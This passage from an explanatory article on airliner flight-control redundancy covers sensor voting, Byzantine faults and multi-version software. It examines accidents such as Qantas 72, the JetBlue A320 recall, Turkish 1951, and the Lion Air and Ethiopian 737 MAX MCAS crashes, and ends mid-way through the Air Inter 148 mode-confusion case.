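Sources disagree about how alike the nine lanes are. Bartley calls them identical, but Yeh's (2005) patent application, *Method and apparatus for obtaining high integrity and availability in multi-channel systems*, describes lanes with different processors and different compilers, the tools that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Palin, posting from an address at the British electronics company GEC-Marconi, writes that three compilers translate the flight control software for three kinds of processor. This probably explains the disagreement, since the lanes then perform identical calculations on different hardware. A flaw in one processor or compiler would affect a minority of the lanes, but a mistake in the original code would reach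 all nine. Airbus has more protection against a programming mistake, while Boeing relies more on the simple analogue path that remains if the digital computers fail.

### Choosing between three readings

Comparing readings also protects the computers from a faulty sensor. Suppose three angle-of-attack sensors read 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees. The mean is 18.3 degrees, above the angle at which a typical airliner wing stalls. Software that used the mean would push the nose down to escape a stall that was not happening. The median, or middle value, is 2.3 degrees, and it stays within the range of the two good readings however wrong the third one is.

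The 777 uses the middle reading from its three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. Bartley explains that if one has failed and the other two disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both readings. With only two readings, there is no majority to indicate which is right.

Suppose two sensors are wrong in the same way and the readings are 2.1, 50.4 and 50.6 degrees. The median is 50.4 and the mean 34.4. A monitor that rejects whichever reading differs most from the others would discard the only correct sensor and report the other two as healthy. Ice can jam two sensors at similar angles, and a mechanic can make the same mistake on both. Voting therefore depends on the same assumption as the fault-tree calculation, that most channels will not fail together.

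Flight control computers can check a sensor against a different kind of measurement. If only one inertial unit remains on an Airbus, the computers use its reading of how fast the nose is rising or falling to estimate the load on the aircraft, then compare the estimate with readings from separate accelerometers. Briere and colleagues call this analytical redundancy. It helps because ice on an external sensor, for instance, does not affect an accelerometer inside the fuselage.

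### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the aircraft's three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs) began to send brief false values, or spikes, in all its flight data. Two minutes later, the primary flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack values by commanding the nose down. The aircraft lost more than 600 feet, throwing unrestrained passengers and crew against the ceiling. Just under three minutes after that, it pitched down again, less sharply, and lost about 400 feet.

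At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

The A330 had three angle-of-attack readings, two of them correct, but the false one got through because the computers did not use the median. They compared all three readings as a check, but normally calculated angle of attack from the average of sensors 1 and 2. These sensors were on opposite sides of the nose, and averaging them was meant to reduce the error that arises when the aircraft flies slightly sideways.

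The weakness was in how the software handled a bad reading. If the readings differed too much, the computers used the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. This protected against a single short spike, and if a reading stayed wrong for longer, the computers rejected the sensor. But FlightGlobal reports that the algorithm could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. If a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid. With the numbers used above, the average of 2.1 and 50.6 is about 26 degrees, and the stall protection would react to that value as designed.

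All three primary computers used this algorithm, so switching from one to another could not remove the flaw. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the investigators' findings that the ADIRU's self-test did not detect the spikes or mark the air data as invalid, and that the manufacturer's failure analysis had not identified this type of failure.

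Airbus changed the software. The ATSB records that the new algorithm still averaged sensors 1 and 2 but dropped the 1.2-second storage period and added other checks. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

The investigators never found what triggered the spikes. The ATSB rejected the main speculation, that a naval radio station near the flight path was responsible, which had grown after another Qantas aircraft had an ADIRU malfunction in the same area that December. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the ATSB's finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Certification allows a hazardous failure about once in 10 million hours. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, but an accident like this one is compatible with that limit.

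### When one unit sends conflicting values

On Qantas 72, the computers received a false value. A faulty unit can also send different values to different computers, for example when a weak electrical signal falls between 0 and 1 and one receiver reads it as 0 while another reads it as 1. Each computer may then vote correctly on the values it received and still reach a different result from the others.

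Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 2019), a reprint of a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger when some of them may be traitors. Lamport, in *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers*, traces the practical problem to aviation in the 1970s, when the oil embargo encouraged interest in aerodynamically unstable aircraft, which would use less fuel but which only a computer could fly.

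The paper proved that, with ordinary messages, healthy units can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. A system therefore needs at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty ones, which means four units for one fault and seven for two.

Three units are not enough to tolerate one that sends false or conflicting values. Suppose unit A sends "up" or "down" to units B and C, which then exchange what they received. B receives "up" from A, but C reports that A sent "down". B would receive these same messages whether A sent conflicting values or C misreported A's value. If C is faulty, B must follow A, so B has to choose "up" in both cases. But if A is faulty, C has received "down" from A and a report of "up" from B, so the same rule makes C choose "down", and the two healthy units act on opposite commands.

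A fourth unit, D, solves this. B, C and D each collect three values, one directly from A and one relayed by each of the other two, and take the majority. If A is faulty and sends "up" to B and C but "down" to D, all three collect two "ups" and one "down", so they agree. If D is faulty instead, B and C each still have two correct values, so the majority is correct whatever D sends.

The same reasoning covers larger systems. If 3f units could tolerate f faults, three computers could each imitate f of those units and together tolerate one faulty computer, which is impossible. A single voter that takes the median needs only 2f + 1 inputs, but this system needs more units because the healthy ones must also agree with one another. It needs fewer if the units can attach unforgeable signatures to their messages, since C could not then invent a message from A.

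The proof does not depend on why a unit misbehaves, so it covers a hostile computer as well as a broken one. But it holds only while the number of bad units stays within the limit, and an error or attack that affects every copy of a program immediately pushes the number past that limit.

In June 2020, disagreement between healthy channels disabled three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 landing at Taipei's Songshan airport. The Aviation Safety Network reports the Taiwanese investigators' explanation that the command and monitor channels in each computer were running noticeably out of step. At touchdown, the computers switched to the steering law for the ground while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. The first computer's two channels then calculated rudder commands that differed by more than the threshold, so it shut down. The second and third computers took over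 in turn and shut down for the same reason.

The aircraft lost its thrust reversers, automatic brakes and ground spoilers, the wing panels that help slow it after landing. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. None of the 87 people aboard was hurt. The monitors had worked as designed when they took three usable computers out of service within moments.

Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that this was a Byzantine failure and that Lamport's solution would have prevented it. Driscoll, a Honeywell engineer who specialises in such faults, makes the same diagnosis in a message titled *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021). Driscoll expected the recommended changes to make a repeat less likely without removing the cause, and mentions an earlier Byzantine failure among the same components of an A330.

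The Boeing 777's flight controls have only partial protection. They use a mechanism similar to signed messages, which Driscoll says offers less provable coverage than a full exchange of values. By the time the designers learned of the problem, the data network no longer had enough spare capacity for the full method. Honeywell built complete protection into the 777's cockpit information system, so the method is practical on an airliner, but it has to be in the design from the start.

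### JetBlue 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise without a command from the crew. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, cites preliminary American information that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably occurred during a switch from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

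The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout. The NTSB counted 18 passengers and four cabin crew with minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, which also quotes a maintenance report that traced the pitch-down to ELAC 2. Even in a drop this small, the sudden change in vertical speed can lift anyone without a seat belt off the floor.

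Some accounts describe a much larger fall. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, repeats a website's claim that the aircraft lost about 14,500 feet in five minutes and another 12,200 in the next five, but warns that the site might not be reliable. Those figures average 2,900 and 2,440 feet per minute, which are ordinary rates for a descent to land, and they fit the later diversion to Tampa. Treating them as part of the upset makes a fault of a few seconds look like a ten-minute loss of control.

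Airbus investigated and, on 28 November, told airlines that ELACs with ELAC B hardware were vulnerable to solar flares when they ran a recent software version, L104. High-energy particles can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Software can guard against this by keeping duplicate values or checking for corrupted ones, so a new version could be more vulnerable than the old one on the same hardware. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying more passengers.

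The order covered some 6,000 aircraft, about 60 per cent of the A320 family in service. Most needed only a return to the previous software, L103+, but about 1,000 of the oldest needed a hardware change, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025). Many airlines did the work overnight, and American Airlines had only four of its 209 affected aircraft left to fix by the next morning. But Avianca, with 70 per cent of its fleet affected, stopped selling tickets until 8 December, and Jetstar and All Nippon Airways cancelled about 90 flights each.

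The cause of the fault is less certain than the remedy. Aviation Week reported at the time that the exact combination of factors was unclear. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation was unremarkable on the day of the flight and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system was the more likely cause. Either kind of particle could corrupt the same memory, so the uncertainty is more about what triggered the fault than about the weakness in the software.

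EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July to replace the emergency order, lists an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The directive keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later approved versions as well as L103+. It also explains why such a small drop led to such a large recall. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could load the aircraft's structure beyond its strength.

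The command and monitor channels should have stopped a corrupted command. They may have done so, but only after the confirmation delay, when the elevator had already moved. Alternatively, the handover itself may have disturbed the elevator. The preliminary findings do not show which happened. In either case, the autopilot detected that the aircraft had left its altitude and flew it back.

Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, was most surprised that an update had made the system worse. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that software it was not responsible for supported the function in question. The previous version, L103+, had years of service as evidence of its reliability, but that evidence did not apply to L104. Returning to L103+ was therefore sensible even before anyone fully understood the failure.

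### The same mistake in every copy

A more recent fault also came with a software update. In late August 2026, Boeing warned 737 MAX operators that the aircraft's automatic navigation could fail if the crew changed the route after a go-around (an abandoned landing attempt). Pilots might then have to fly manually, without some autopilot functions. This account comes from *WSJ* (2026), the Azerbaijani news agency Report's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article.

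Boeing told airlines that the fault did not threaten safety. That is plausible as long as the crew notices that the navigation function is lost, since the 737's pilots can fly without it. But a go-around is a busy time to lose it, and the aircraft is often close to the ground. Boeing was working with GE Aerospace, which wrote the software, on a procedure to restore the function and on a permanent fix. Southwest and United refused new aircraft with the faulty version and asked for the earlier one.

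A second flight management computer running the same program would make the same error, so comparing the two would not reveal it. Running different software on the second computer helps only to the extent that different programmers make different mistakes.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases.

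Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would explain, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. Some of the programmers had made logically different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation the year before. Some situations are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate tend to fail in the same places. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard, that a tenth of programs fail in each of them, and that none fail elsewhere. On average, a program fails in 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, situations. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together in one situation in a million. Because their failures are concentrated in the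 hard situations, they fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, situations, a hundred times as often.

Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of multiple versions, and other critics objected to the experiment's methods and argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented many of the shared failures. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their data support that reply. Majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate 19-fold, from about 700 per million cases for a single version to about 37 across all possible groups of three. However, the rate would have fallen below 2 per million if the failures had been independent.

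The experiment used students and a small program, so its figures do not carry over to an airliner. The finding that programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs applies more widely, so engineers cannot multiply two programs' failure rates to claim a combined rate of one in a billion. According to Briere and colleagues, Airbus treats its use of different software as an additional precaution, not as a reason to make the development process less rigorous. This is the right approach because the size of the benefit is unknown.

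Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the mathematics in 1989 and reached a more hopeful result. If two teams use methods that make different situations hard, their programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This favours giving the teams different tasks over merely keeping them apart. The A320's SECs fit that advice better than a second team's version of the ELAC program would, because they have a different specification and do less.

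## Accidents in which automation trusted one false sensor

Comparing sensors protects an aircraft only if the software that acts on the readings makes the comparison. In three Boeing 737 accidents, an automatic function relied on one sensor that gave false readings, while a matching sensor on the other side of the aircraft was correct. Nobody had entered a wrong instruction, and the software worked as designed. These are probably the closest recorded cases to automation flying an airliner into the ground, although the pilots had some chance to stop it each time.

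### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people aboard. Its left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, as if the aircraft were already on the ground, while the right one was correct. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) explains that the autothrottle used the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left one marked its reading as unusable. The left altimeter sent −8 feet as a valid measurement, so the autothrottle kept using it.

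In a normal landing, the autothrottle closes the throttles just before touchdown, in a mode called "retard flare". This mode starts when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended more than 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling the speed and the autopilot is not holding an altitude. The false reading met the height condition throughout the approach. The crew met the other conditions by flying normally. They extended the flaps to 15, then took the autopilot out of altitude hold to descend from 2,000 feet. The engines went to idle about a minute and a half before the stall warning.

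| Local time | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10:24:20 | 2,000 ft | 168 knots | Autothrottle moves the engines to idle |
| 10:24:46 | 1,300 ft | 169 knots | Aircraft reaches the glide path, the slope down to the runway |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | 144 knots | Speed falls below the selected value |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | 107 knots | Control columns shake to warn of a stall |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 ft | Stalled | A pilot selects full power |
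| 10:26:02 | Ground | Stalled | Aircraft hits a field 1.5 km short of the runway |

At first, idle power looked right because the aircraft had to slow down and descend anyway. Air traffic control had turned it towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path. Once it reached the glide path, the autothrottle kept the engines at idle as if the aircraft were landing. The right-hand autopilot, which used the correct altimeter, was still flying the approach and held the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

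The crew had several clues. Both main displays showed the word RETARD, and the captain's also showed −8 feet. A false landing gear warning had sounded several times, and the pilots had talked about a radio altimeter fault. But their manuals didn't mention that this fault could affect the autothrottle. The crew were also busy. It was a training flight, and in the 24 seconds before the stall warning they were working through a landing checklist. The airline's rules required them to finish it by 1,000 feet or abandon the approach. A third pilot, who was there to catch mistakes, was exchanging messages with the cabin crew.

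When the control column shook to warn of a stall, the first officer pushed the thrust levers about halfway forward. The captain then took control, and the autothrottle, still engaged, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full power. The crash killed nine people, including all three pilots, and injured 120. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that an immediate, correct recovery would have kept the aircraft flying.

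Boeing had known about this failure. In 2004 its safety review board looked at two flights on which negative altimeter readings had triggered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, it decided that pilots would have enough warning to step in. Other flights partly supported that view. The crash aircraft had the same fault on two flights in the two days before the accident, and both crews disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely. Neither crew reported the fault, which made it look rarer than it was. Crews on four flights after the accident also coped, though by then Boeing had told airlines about it.

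The Dutch investigators thought Boeing could reasonably have seen the danger and should have told pilots about it. Boeing replied that it couldn't write a practical checklist for a fault that triggered no alert. *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* (Duvar English) cites a later *New York Times* investigation, which found that unpublished expert reports had put more blame on Boeing's design choices and safety assessments. The published report did criticise Boeing, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight the design deserved compared with the crew's mistakes.

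### What MCAS did

The other two accidents involved the 737 MAX, an updated 737 with larger engines. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of these engines led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail that carries the elevator) to bring the nose down.

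MCAS activated only in manual flight with the flaps fully retracted, when the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. One activation could move the stabiliser by about 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, and MCAS moved it back when the measured angle of attack fell.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but doing so also reset the system. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again from the stabiliser's current position. The limit applied only to each activation, so repeated activations could add up to more than the limit. If the sensor was stuck at a high value and the pilot made only short corrections, each correction would undo only part of the movement, and the stabiliser would eventually get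 close to the end of its travel.

Pilots instinctively pull back on the column when the nose drops, which moves the elevator. On the 737, pulling back normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but it did not interrupt MCAS. The stabiliser is also much larger than the elevator, so if it tilts far enough, even a hard pull cannot hold the nose up. The force needed increases with speed.

### Lion Air 610

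On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after several days of faulty speed and altitude readings. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error.

MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on the next flight, to Jakarta. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the captain noticed the trim moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim. The captain switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight. After landing, they reported the disagreeing instruments but didn't mention the shaking column or the cutout switches, which were the details most likely to have shown how serious the fault was.

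A different crew flew the aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. In the timeline below, one unit of trim is one degree of stabiliser movement, 4 is neutral, and lower numbers mean the stabiliser is pushing the nose down.

| Local time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 06:20:40 | Aircraft lifts off with the captain's column shaking | About 6 |
| 06:22:33 | Flaps retract, and automatic trim runs nose-down for 10 seconds | 3.8 |
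| 06:22:41 | Captain trims nose-up and calls for flaps, which keep MCAS off for over two minutes | 4.7 |
| 06:25:27 | Flaps retract again; MCAS runs repeatedly and the captain corrects it | Mostly 5 to 6 |
| 06:30:48 | Captain asks the first officer to take control | About 5 |
| 06:31:00 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds; the first officer trims back for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS runs for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
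| 06:31:43 | MCAS runs for 4 seconds; the first officer is pulling with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force | 0.3 |
| 06:31:54 | Flight data recording ends | |

The NTSB counted more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in the last six minutes. The captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet for most of that time by trimming for several seconds after each one. After he handed over control, the first officer trimmed for one to four seconds at a time, too briefly to cancel the movements. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute as it neared the Java Sea, and the crash killed everyone aboard.

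Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The first officer spent much of the flight looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was a sensible response to the instruments but did not address the trim. Their manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with uncommanded nose-down trim, including use of the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 therefore had information the Lion Air pilots lacked. The flight left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people aboard. The figures below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

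| Local time | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Left angle-of-attack reading begins to rise to 74.5 degrees; the right one peaks at 15.3 | 5.6 |
| 08:39:23 | Crew engages the autopilot, which disconnects after about half a minute | 4.6 |
| 08:40:00 | Flaps are up; MCAS runs for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS runs for 7 seconds, until the captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
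| 08:40:38 | Crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 08:41:56 | First officer reports that the manual trim is not working | 2.3 |
| 08:43:11 | Electric trim is on again; crew makes two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 08:43:21 | MCAS runs for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 08:43:44 | Recording ends at about 500 knots, with the nose more than 40 degrees down | |

Before MCAS activated, the false reading had already lowered the captain's displayed speed and altitude and set off the stall warning. It also produced a false minimum speed, higher than the speed the crew had selected, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate.

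The crew used the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated. MCAS issued its next command five seconds later, but the switches kept the stabiliser from moving. They also disabled the pilots' own electric trim while the stabiliser was still more than two units below its position before the first activation. The pilots had to pull with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for the next two and a half minutes, and the nose dropped when only one of them pulled.

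They could not fix this with the hand wheel because they were flying too fast. Airflow presses on the stabiliser and makes the wheel harder to turn, and pulling on the column adds to the load. The aircraft passed its 340-knot limit at 08:41:21 with the engines still near take-off power. The false sensor contributed to this by making the left and right airspeeds disagree, which caused the flight management computer to stop sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The crew received no explicit alert about this.

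The recorder data show that the crew then restored electric power to the trim, presumably because they could not move it by hand. They pressed the nose-up switches only briefly, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. The two MAX crashes killed 346 people.

### How MCAS passed certification

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, tightening turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly. That version could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser needs to move further to have the same effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now make a large movement soon after take-off.

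Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change and did not change its severity class. The NTSB found that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The explicit ban on single failures did not apply at that rating, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the moving trim wheel and the heavier column, trim the aircraft at once and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing assumed the same for all its models, which was consistent with FAA guidance. Its pilots tested the assumption in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. But they did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement, so the test left out the shaking column and the speed and altitude warnings that the fault would also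 cause.

Three airline crews are known to have faced the fault, and only one landed safely. Three cases are too few to calculate a failure rate, but they contradict a safety analysis that assumes the crew always succeeds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains why outside checks did not correct the rating. The FAA had set up the review team with its own staff and members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety documents as MCAS grew, and had never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it sent to the FAA. The information was spread over so many documents that it was difficult to judge whether the system complied with the rules.

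The approval process encouraged this piecemeal view. The FAA approved the MAX as an amendment to a design it had first certified in 1967, and the rules for amended designs focus on the parts that change and the areas they affect. The review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, but that the process did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or how pilots would experience them.

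The FAA had also delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticised the FAA for having "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and too little involvement to judge Boeing's work independently. It did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. Some FAA engineers overseeing the project had limited experience of important technical areas, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the regulator.

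During certification, references to MCAS were removed from the draft crew manual. As a result, the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system and could not properly assess it. *PBS's Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX (2019)* reported that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The review's own summary states only that "a decision was made" to remove the material.

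### Design, maintenance or crew?

Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their report and describes Boeing as the catalyst in a chain of events that also required the other factors.

*AeroInside's Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB and the French bureau BEA criticised the Ethiopian report. *AviationPros' Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error (2023)* calls the disagreement a rare split between agencies working on the same investigation.

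The NTSB objected that the Ethiopian report had left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also pointed out that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that "appropriate crew management", following the procedures available at the time, would have allowed the pilots to recover. The article also notes that regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions but had not required formal training.

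The NTSB is probably right that the aircraft was recoverable for the first few minutes. A crew that reduced power and trimmed the stabiliser back before using the cutout switches would have found the aircraft much easier to fly. But this does little to excuse the design. A bird strike on a sensor is an ordinary event, and this one left the crew a few minutes to do several things in the right order while their instruments disagreed and the control column shook. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor first among the MAX's safety issues and the repeated MCAS commands second.

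After the Indonesian report, Boeing said its new software would prevent the flight control conditions of the Lion Air accident "from ever happening again".

### What changed

The second crash led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months, according to *Flightradar24's Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. Boeing made three main changes to MCAS:

- It activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
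- It activates only once in response to a false high reading.
- Its movement of the stabiliser always stays small enough for a pilot to overcome with the control column.

When the two sensors disagree, the software can switch MCAS off without identifying which one is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. If both sensors were wrong in the same way, the other two changes would limit the harm, because neither depends on a correct reading. Both crews would have had a much better chance of survival if the original design had included even one of the three changes.

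The wider reforms deal with the assumptions behind the design. The NTSB's seven recommendations in 2019 included "robust tools and methods" to check how pilots will handle dangerous failures, and changes to cockpit alerts, procedures or training where pilots may not respond as the manufacturer assumes (*The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019*). The NTSB also wanted cockpit tools to help crews work out which of many alerts matters most.

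In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which called for realistic pilot response times. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine a manufacturer whose managers interfere with these employees' work.

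In 2026, the 737 MAX must still have the MCAS changes to fly, and a further safeguard is being phased in. In December 2022, Congress gave Boeing more time to certify the remaining MAX versions under older cockpit-alerting rules. In return, it required a third source of angle-of-attack data, which software calculates from other measurements. Airlines must add this third source to their existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification, along with a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

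## Accidents in which crews misread what the automation was doing

An autopilot with accurate sensors and working computers can still fly an aircraft into a mountain if the crew has unknowingly set it to descend too steeply. Automation can also stop doing something the pilots rely on, such as holding the airspeed, without their noticing. The six accidents below involved misunderstandings like these. Only two were controlled flight into terrain. In three others, the aircraft stalled and the crew lost control, and in the sixth the aircraft became too slow to reach the runway.

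| Flight | Deaths | What the crew did not realise | Type of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 (1992) | 87 of 96 | The aircraft was descending about four times too fast | Flight into terrain |
| China Airlines 140 (1994) | 264 of 271 | The autopilot was trimming the nose up against the pilot | Loss of control |
| American 965 (1995) | 159 of 163 | The route led to the wrong radio beacon | Flight into terrain |
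| Air France 447 (2009) | 228 of 228 | The aircraft had stalled | Loss of control |
| Asiana 214 (2013) | 3 of 307 | The autothrottle had stopped controlling the speed | Landing short of the runway |
| AirAsia 8501 (2014) | 162 of 162 | The aircraft had stalled | Loss of control |

### How pilots lose track of the mode

Researchers began studying mode confusion after pilots reported it on the computerised flight decks of the late 1980s. Sarter and Woods (1993), working at Ohio State University for NASA, had 20 experienced airline pilots fly a simulated trip designed to expose gaps in their understanding of the automation. Most of the difficulties arose because pilots didn't know which mode was active or misunderstood how the system's functions fitted together.

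Two years later, Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* that flexible automation demands more of pilots. A pilot who can descend in several modes must choose one, know how it behaves and keep checking that it is still active. If designers add modes without making them easier to follow, they create new ways for pilots to make mistakes.

Automation can change modes to prevent excessive speed as well as to level off at a selected altitude. In September 1994, a TAROM Airbus A310 approaching Paris Orly exceeded the speed limit for its flaps. To protect them, the automation switched from the selected descent to a mode that aimed for the altitude on the selector panel. The crew had already set this to an altitude above the aircraft for a possible go-around, so the engines sped up to make it climb. The crew pushed against the climb, and the aircraft pitched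 steeply up and stalled. They recovered at about 800 feet, and everyone survived.

The display may do little to draw attention to such a change. On the A320, a white box surrounds the new mode's abbreviation for ten seconds. Pilots can notice the box appear in their peripheral vision, but they must look almost directly at the letters to read them. In a later experiment, published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots watched speed, height and attitude far more than the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice automatic changes, and some looked at the new mode without understanding what it meant.

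A NASA paper, *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, distinguishes three problems. A pilot can mistake which mode is active, misunderstand what that mode is doing, or fail to predict what it will do next. A clearer label helps with the first problem but does little for a pilot who reads the label correctly and misunderstands how the mode works.

### Air Inter 148

The Air Inter accident is the classic example of one control with two meanings. On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness. The crew had planned to follow the radio beam of an instrument landing system down towards the runway, then circle to land from the other direction. When the controller warned of a delay, they switched to an approach without such a beam, which required them to set the descent themselves and check their height against their distance from a radio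 beacon.

The captain correctly worked out that the published slope was 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, a typical final approach speed, an aircraft on that slope descends about 850 feet per minute. The autopilot could hold the slope in flight path angle mode, but the crew had been following the controller's headings in a mode that paired heading with vertical speed. A button in the middle of the selector panel switched between the two modes, and a single knob to its right set either the angle or the vertical speed, depending on the mode.

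In flight path angle mode, the panel showed the captain's value as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, it showed only the first two digits of the rate, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The digits were three times as tall as the letters that identified the mode. Turning and pulling the knob was enough to start a descent, so a pilot who forgot to press the button would still see the aircraft descend as expected.

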